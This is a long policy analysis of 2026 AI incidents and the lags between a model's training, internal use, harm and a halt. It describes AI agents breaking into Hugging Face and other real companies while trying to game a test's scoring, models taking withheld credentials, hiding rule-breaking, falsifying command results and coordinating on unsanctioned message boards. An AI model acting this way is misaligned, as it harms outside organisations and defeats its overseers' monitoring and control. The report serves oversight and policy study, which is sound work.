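Anthropic's new safeguards could in principle protect later models too, since the company monitors accounts and traffic across its service and says its broader controls now account for this attack pattern. Graham told the committee that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for the next model.

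Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency. A criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

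Anthropic disrupted these operations only after the attackers had done serious damage. The cases show that banning GTG-1002's accounts and improving detection did not prevent similar attacks through Claude over the following year. They do not show that the new safeguards failed, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and they do not indicate how many other attempts it blocked. They also provide little evidence about how quickly a developer notices harm during its own tests, some of which Anthropic disclosed only months later, in 2026.

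Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its newer Fable and Mythos models and points to the extra safeguards on them. Attackers also had less time to try those models.

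## Claude Mythos Preview: internal use before announcement, 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's first Mythos model, on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the interval at six weeks or more in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

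Customers at the time had Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. Nineteen days later, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Within those nineteen days, someone would have had to notice harm from Opus 4.6, trace it and order a halt, which is less time than Anthropic took to detect and investigate the espionage campaign.

Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos Preview with a few pilot users before 7 April, and an online post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the launch partners also had access well before the announcement. If the release is dated from first outside use, it happened sometime during the six weeks. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model, so if the partners' early access counted as a release,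 the discussion came late.

### Twenty-four hours of checks

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Because Mythos Preview improved so much in training, the company first limited it to a small group for 24 hours while specialists in security and in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities and tried to make it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It refused, and the team found no sign of consistent harmful goals. Research leaders then approved wider use.

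The worst behaviour appeared afterwards, during internal use, when Anthropic recorded "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with early versions. Some versions obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. One published internal code on a public website. When a researcher asked another to stop one evaluation, it shut down many colleagues' evaluations as well. In rare cases the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish users' tasks by means they did not want, rather than pursuing an aim of its own. The damage Anthropic describes is mostly lost work and exposed material, which would not have met a halt trigger set for serious harm.

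According to Anthropic, the check missed this because its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the failures were rare, and a small group could not supply the same variety of tasks as the whole company. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. To find even one case at that rate, the monitoring must have covered more than a million transcripts, whereas staff running 10,000 sessions a day would produce only 420,000 in six weeks. A company whose models do much of its coding can therefore expose rare failures before release faster than one would expect from its number of employees, if someone checks the transcripts.

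Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, and it considers the final version much improved. An order in March that stopped training but not internal use would have left staff with one of the more reckless versions.

### How far ahead the model was

Mythos Preview has been compared directly with Opus 4.6, whereas the espionage case offered only a rough trend from which to guess the successor gap. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

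| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, average steps completed (AI Security Institute) | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Simulated attack, complete runs (AI Security Institute) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Known weaknesses reproduced in open-source software (Anthropic) | 67% | 83% |
| Key insights rediscovered in an unpublished machine-learning task (outside testers) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

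The average number of steps rose by 38 per cent. Complete runs matter more to a regulator, because an attacker who gets halfway through a network may achieve very little. But ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models were equally capable, all three successes would still go to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for a real gap comes from the tests taken together, including one in which the models tried to turn bugs in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

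The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so more computing would probably have raised its score.

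This gap was probably larger than usual. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as greater than the difference between the company's previous releases. Its models' scores on a combined index of tests had also been rising 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when Anthropic took the faster period to have started. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by its human researchers, but it has published little of the evidence.

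The gap had widened by May, when the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the model, also called Mythos Preview. This version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, which the April version had failed. A regulator who used the April results to judge how much a halt would achieve would soon have had figures that were too low.

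Releasing a model doesn't necessarily give customers all of its abilities either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a companion model, Fable 5, in June 2026, it set Fable 5 to pass cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, so the cybersecurity abilities available to Fable 5's users were still well below those of the company's best model.

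OpenAI also had an unreleased model when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That model had performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition, and AI Frontiers reported that it would not be released for months. A halt ordered when Adam Raine's parents sued over GPT-4o later that month would therefore have come after OpenAI had built at least two newer models, one on sale and one unreleased. However, the competition measures only mathematical ability, so the result doesn't show that the unreleased model was better than GPT-5 at hacking or anything else that might worry a regulator.

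### What outsiders could learn

In March 2026, a reader who relied only on Anthropic's regular publications would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that Opus 4.6 was the best model Anthropic had. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a wider risk report every three to six months. The most capable model in its February risk report was Opus 4.6.

Government organisations, Epoch AI (which tracks AI progress) and METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own) tested Mythos Preview before its release, so they knew more than other outsiders. A regulator might have learned of the model from one of them, but only if that tester was free to share the information.

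Asking the company directly doesn't guarantee an answer. In August 2026, after Anthropic disclosed breaches during its own tests, Casar, a member of Congress, asked how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised container in the past year. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter on 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question. It can't be answered from the published rates for Mythos Preview, because they cover one model over a few weeks.

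Researchers have proposed that developers routinely disclose such information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out questions about internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They include how far those models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, especially where there has been a sudden jump in a field such as hacking. Anyone deciding on a halt would need that answer to estimate the successor gap. The questions also cover how long a model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training system an expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to get the model to fool its monitors.

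A report every 90 days could easily have missed the six weeks before Mythos Preview's announcement, but Charnock and colleagues would also have developers publish benchmark scores at any major internal update that comes sooner. Maheshwari and colleagues, who designed their guide to fit laws that already cover internal use, want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Either rule would have required a report on Mythos Preview at about the time staff began using it.

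Developers have some reason to object to disclosure, since it might reveal that a new model is coming and competitors might respond by speeding up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence. That would be enough for a halt, because only the person who can order it needs to know about the successor.

### How long outside testers get

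Outsiders who test a model before release often have only days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to gather the figures from system cards and testers' reports, then spot-checked them, so individual entries may contain errors. Many other tests had no published duration.

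| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks' access, 3 weeks' testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
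| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for that long, from 10 July to 7 August 2025, but its evaluation took only three of the four weeks. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken a significant amount of time.

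These periods also come before release, and by then staff may have been using the model for weeks. If outsiders had first needed 20 business days with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could not have started using it until about 24 March. Although Anthropic used the model for six weeks before announcing it, the outside testers who examined its ability to do AI research were "severely time constrained". They could run only a limited number of experiments, and Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound.

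### Reasons for the gap to stay small

A developer that withholds its best model loses sales while its rivals catch up, and the short testing periods suggest that companies feel this pressure to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced, but withheld, Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed.

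Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, and by May a newer version of the model had outperformed GPT-5.5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. GPT-5.5's release made a halt harder to design, because an order covering only Anthropic would have left a comparable model on the market.

Counting unreleased models can also exaggerate the gap, because some are prototypes. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and the company did not expect to use it widely, even internally. A regulator could reasonably ignore a model like that when deciding on a halt.

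Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2 and described it to reporters as one of many exploratory versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). But the model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was less sure of this assessment than of earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Anthropic published the risk report on 14 August, a month after the period it covered ended on 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out.

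### Models that may stay inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

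An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

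The report has too many sources to be easily dismissed as the complaint of a few unhappy employees, but all of them are anonymous. Mills gives no test scores, so readers cannot tell whether "far more powerful" means a larger gap than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Her clearest examples are in mathematics, where unreleased models from both companies had produced proofs. Her sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a misleading account of it. If so, a short check before internal use would be even less reliable than it was in February.

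The models may not stay unreleased. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which would mean releasing the models they were worried about. A compromise under discussion was to offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report, adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use.

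When a developer releases its best model, customers have the most capable model it has trained until it trains a better one. If the developer keeps training models but stops releasing them, the gap between its best model and the one customers use can grow with every training run. Harm to customers would then come from an increasingly old model, and a halt on releases would make no difference at a company that had already stopped releasing its best models.

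## The Hugging Face breach: harm from a model that was never released, 2026

A model can harm outsiders without being released. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models working through tasks on their own, which OpenAI was using to measure the models' hacking ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

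The breach is the strongest counterexample to the claim that serious harm comes from old, released models. No customer had used the research model, and OpenAI had reportedly begun training it only a month earlier.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several of its systems. They went from one machine to administrator control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

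The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were being tested on ExploitGym, where each task is to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet and decided that Hugging Face might hold something useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of these agents already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI did not run.

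### A month from training to harm

The training date, 11 June, comes from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a written chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's own post is less exact and describes reinforcement learning runs for several research models, including this one, that began in May and June. The model had presumably been pretrained by then, so many of its abilities may have been more than a month old.

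OpenAI gives no date for the end of training. On 25 July it stopped the model's training as well as its use, which suggests that some training was still going on. The total lag could therefore have been zero, and if the June date is right, it was at most 44 days. For GPT-4o the lag would have been at least four months and possibly more than fifteen.

OpenAI's own experiments gave the model enough chances to fail without any public use. The experiments began on 8 July and involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found and used a message board that was not supposed to exist, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6 per cent of the agents used the board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack.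 A failure that common appears almost as soon as a company runs the test.

The test conditions probably made the behavior so common. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. After the breach, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

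The company produced this result itself, and others have had little time to challenge it. But with the invented session numbers used earlier, a hundredfold difference is enough for a rare failure to appear as soon inside the company as outside it.

### The signals OpenAI missed

The last column of the table counts days from the start of the breach on 11 July. Negative numbers are days before it.

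| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents use a Hugging Face user's exposed credential | −59 |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access through an internal server; around this time a team at OpenAI notices disallowed access | −46 |
| 11 June | OpenAI reportedly begins training the research model | −30 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue | −14 |
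| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage | −7 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | −4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert and begins stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 |
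| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run | 48 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 54 |

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. It also saw an agent posting on a message board that agents had built on a server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI did not close the agents' route to the internet. On 26 May other agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

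A halt on 26 May would have come 16 days before the research model's training reportedly began, giving OpenAI the chance to repair the training environment before the model learned from it. The company later found that some training runs had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of them. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. Repairing the environment might not have removed the tendency altogether, because OpenAI believes it arose partly from legitimate training in which agents work together.

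The second warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it went down. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's maker about the weakness. The repair also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight (UTC). By the end of 8 July they had a new message board.

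The halt in early July therefore lasted about two days. OpenAI treated the event as a server security fault and repaired the server, but did not address the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. However, one team had seen the board in May, and the 27 June responders had also identified it. The 2022 complaint about Bing's chatbot had been overlooked in a similar way.

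These signals are easier to pick out in hindsight than they were at the time. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI was running many tests at once, with so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The system used for tests was not monitored by default. But administrator control of an internal server was clearly serious, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

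There may have been an earlier warning. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and sent unusual files to the company's servers. Other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, though they saw no evidence of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report mentions an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go further. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the probing in May, so it is weaker evidence of a missed warning than the later alerts.

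Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, an investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman published in The New York Times on 29 September 2026. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, the investigation reports. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. In the text published by DT Next, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

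Unlike the alerts of May and June, these emails concerned a gap in oversight rather than a particular event. They would not have met a trigger that required an incident, or even a near miss. But they make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and suspected an autonomous AI agent, but did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

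Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged strange activity on the package server. The activity was part of a new attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence.

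OpenAI's first public statement, the next day, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only with that company's help. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI realised what its agents were doing. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have kept investigating only whether it was itself a victim. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, since it had the server's name.

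The lags after the harm were short:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of the breach to OpenAI's recognition of the cause (detection lag) | 9 days |
| Recognition to telling Hugging Face (disclosure lag to the victim) | same day |
| Recognition to telling the public (disclosure lag to the public) | 1 day |
| Recognition to stopping all training and use of the research model | 5 days |
| Internal team's first sighting of internet access to public disclosure | about 56 days |

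Of those 56 days, 46 passed before the breach began. Perfect detection from 11 July onwards would have shortened that period by nine days and spared Hugging Face most of the intrusion, but acting on the May sighting could have prevented the breach.

The case also shows that outsiders can sometimes detect harm from an internal model without being told about the model. Kwon and Casper had argued that internal use gives outsiders no signals. Hugging Face had a clear signal but did not know who the attacker was. Detection depended on Hugging Face being a capable technology company that kept good records and checked them. A smaller organisation might not have noticed, leaving OpenAI's own logs as the only evidence.

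### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

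Their main finding is that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a large shared effort to fool ExploitGym's scoring. The agents seemed to be looking for information about the scorer more than for answers to individual tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather it for the group. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified a command's result in the record in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. These were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They did not succeed in altering the original transcripts during the period studied. A more cautious model that did the same thing without filling a server with messages would have left much less for the company and its investigators to find. *The Hugging Face attack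 surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the internet access in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI also left the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and its own investigation and planned repairs outside the investigators' scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of what staff knew in May and June, and why they did not act, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

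OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

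METR calls the arrangement a strong precedent. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong objected to such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that legislation make such investigations compulsory above a certain severity. Both views are reasonable. The transcripts show in detail what the agents did, and they are much better evidence than outsiders had after the espionage campaign through Claude Code. But somebody deciding whether to halt OpenAI's training would need to know whether other models behaved the same way and whether the repairs worked, and the investigators were not allowed to look into either.

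### What the halt reached

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, and had blocked new ones by the next day. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the incident, wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. This first halt was broad because it applied to a kind of use, whichever model was involved.

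A narrower halt followed for the research model. OpenAI reported that all work with the model's family was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The next day it found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still in light use. Although OpenAI controlled every computer involved, it took nine days after making the connection to find this version. A regulator who ordered the same halt would have depended on the company's list of what was running.

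Stopping the research model cost OpenAI little in sales, since it had no customers and only a few researchers used it. It is harder to say what happened to the models that OpenAI planned to sell.

By then OpenAI was running a relative of its next model, Astra. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents using this relative found material left behind by the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. They then took control of a research cluster. OpenAI stresses that the relative was not meant for release and differed from Astra in its post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a good reason not to assume that Astra would have done the same. But two separately trained models attacked OpenAI's systems in the same set of tests, so stopping only the one that led the Hugging Face breach would have left the problem in place.

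Public statements in July did little to clarify which models to worry about. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. On 28 July the company clarified that the second model was a prototype never intended for release, and that no model it planned to release soon had helped to break into Hugging Face. The same day, an Axios article said Sam Altman was in Washington to promote a quick rollout of the model that had just hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's update did not mention the Astra relative. The company described that model's role in the technical report four weeks later.

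| Model | Part in the events of July | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Led the breach of Hugging Face | All training and use by 25 July, and a remaining version of the family on 29 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5 per cent of the activity | Some research use; customers kept access |
| Relative of Astra | Attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | The hacking tests; OpenAI gives no separate date for the model |
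| Astra | None in the breach, according to OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and some other work for longer |
| Future versions of Astra | None | Larger reinforcement learning runs, with the large run restarting on 28 August |

The objection to harm-based halts is therefore right that another advanced model was already in use, but wrong about the source of the harm, which was a very new model. The halt stopped that model within two weeks of the breach. Astra was still in training when the halt interrupted it.

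### The pause in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) had reported on 28 July that Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training. If he meant the same two-week pause, it would have ended by 11 August, and anyone outside OpenAI who relied on the announcement would have learned of it at least a week after it ended.

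OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and early evidence about Astra. In early August, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach.

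The dates help to separate the two reasons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, bases its conclusion about Astra on tests from "the past few days". Altman had spoken of the pause more than a week earlier, so the breach probably prompted it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also says that the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. The longer hold on larger runs probably had both causes.

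Those larger runs were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large one on 28 August, 39 days after connecting its agents to the breach, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It did not say exactly when the hold began, so the hold on the large run lasted at most 39 days if the breach caused it. A halt of this kind reaches further than one on the model at fault because it delays a model that does not exist yet. The halt was voluntary, and OpenAI decided which runs to stop and when they were safe to resume.

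Meanwhile, smaller-scale training continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than pause for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify a model's alignment internally.

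### What changed in Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra would arrive soon and was substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). The release began two days later, 45 days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the breach. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. It had slowed the release because the model might be rated "Critical", so the breach alone does not explain the delay or the restrictions.

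OpenAI attributes three changes to the breach. Some of Astra's training stopped for two weeks. When work resumed, OpenAI required stronger isolation between the models and the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers, a substantial increase that is some evidence OpenAI took the change seriously. However, the strictest rules for Astra came from the rating. After 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

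All three changes concern the conditions in which OpenAI trained and tested Astra, and it is less certain that they changed the model itself. OpenAI says it strengthened the training meant to keep its models within bounds and now requires more evidence of good behaviour before continuing. Pausing for two weeks does not undo anything that earlier training rewarded, so the useful evidence would be results from the same test on Astra before and after the pause. The technical report describes a suitable test, which measures how readily a model attacks outside infrastructure. But the improvement it reports came from adding instructions and software around a model, and it gives no result for retraining Astra. In August Altman still described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment".

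OpenAI similarly says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew the details of the breach when it made the claim, and no outsider has tested it. An alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

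The rule for responding to an alert may therefore matter more than the monitor. Under the new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the run, because they had already confirmed that the agents were moving through the network. The rule still relies on employees to interrupt work that executives want finished. In September, OpenAI had to pause its most capable models again.

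## Breaches during tests that were found or disclosed months later, 2026

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach, with help from a victim that had noticed the attack. Earlier in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests without anyone at those companies realising. Anthropic and OpenAI had records of their models' actions, but the searches that uncovered these breaches began only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

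| Company and model | Breach | Company learned | Victim or government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | from April | 23–24 July | from 27 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini, version undisclosed | May | late July | by 18 September | 18 September |
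| OpenAI: unreleased model, Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI: unnamed model, a real website | date unknown | 29 July | by 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta: reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | date unknown | date unknown | date unknown | by 6 August |

### What the models did

Anthropic's breaches happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

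According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

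Anthropic says it regularly runs these tests before releasing a model. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, about six months before the company learned of the breach. Mythos 5 may also have attacked outsiders before its release in June, but the order is less certain because Irregular also runs baseline models for comparison.

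Gemini broke into three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It guessed passwords to enter one company's network and used login details it found online to enter the other two. Google said Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

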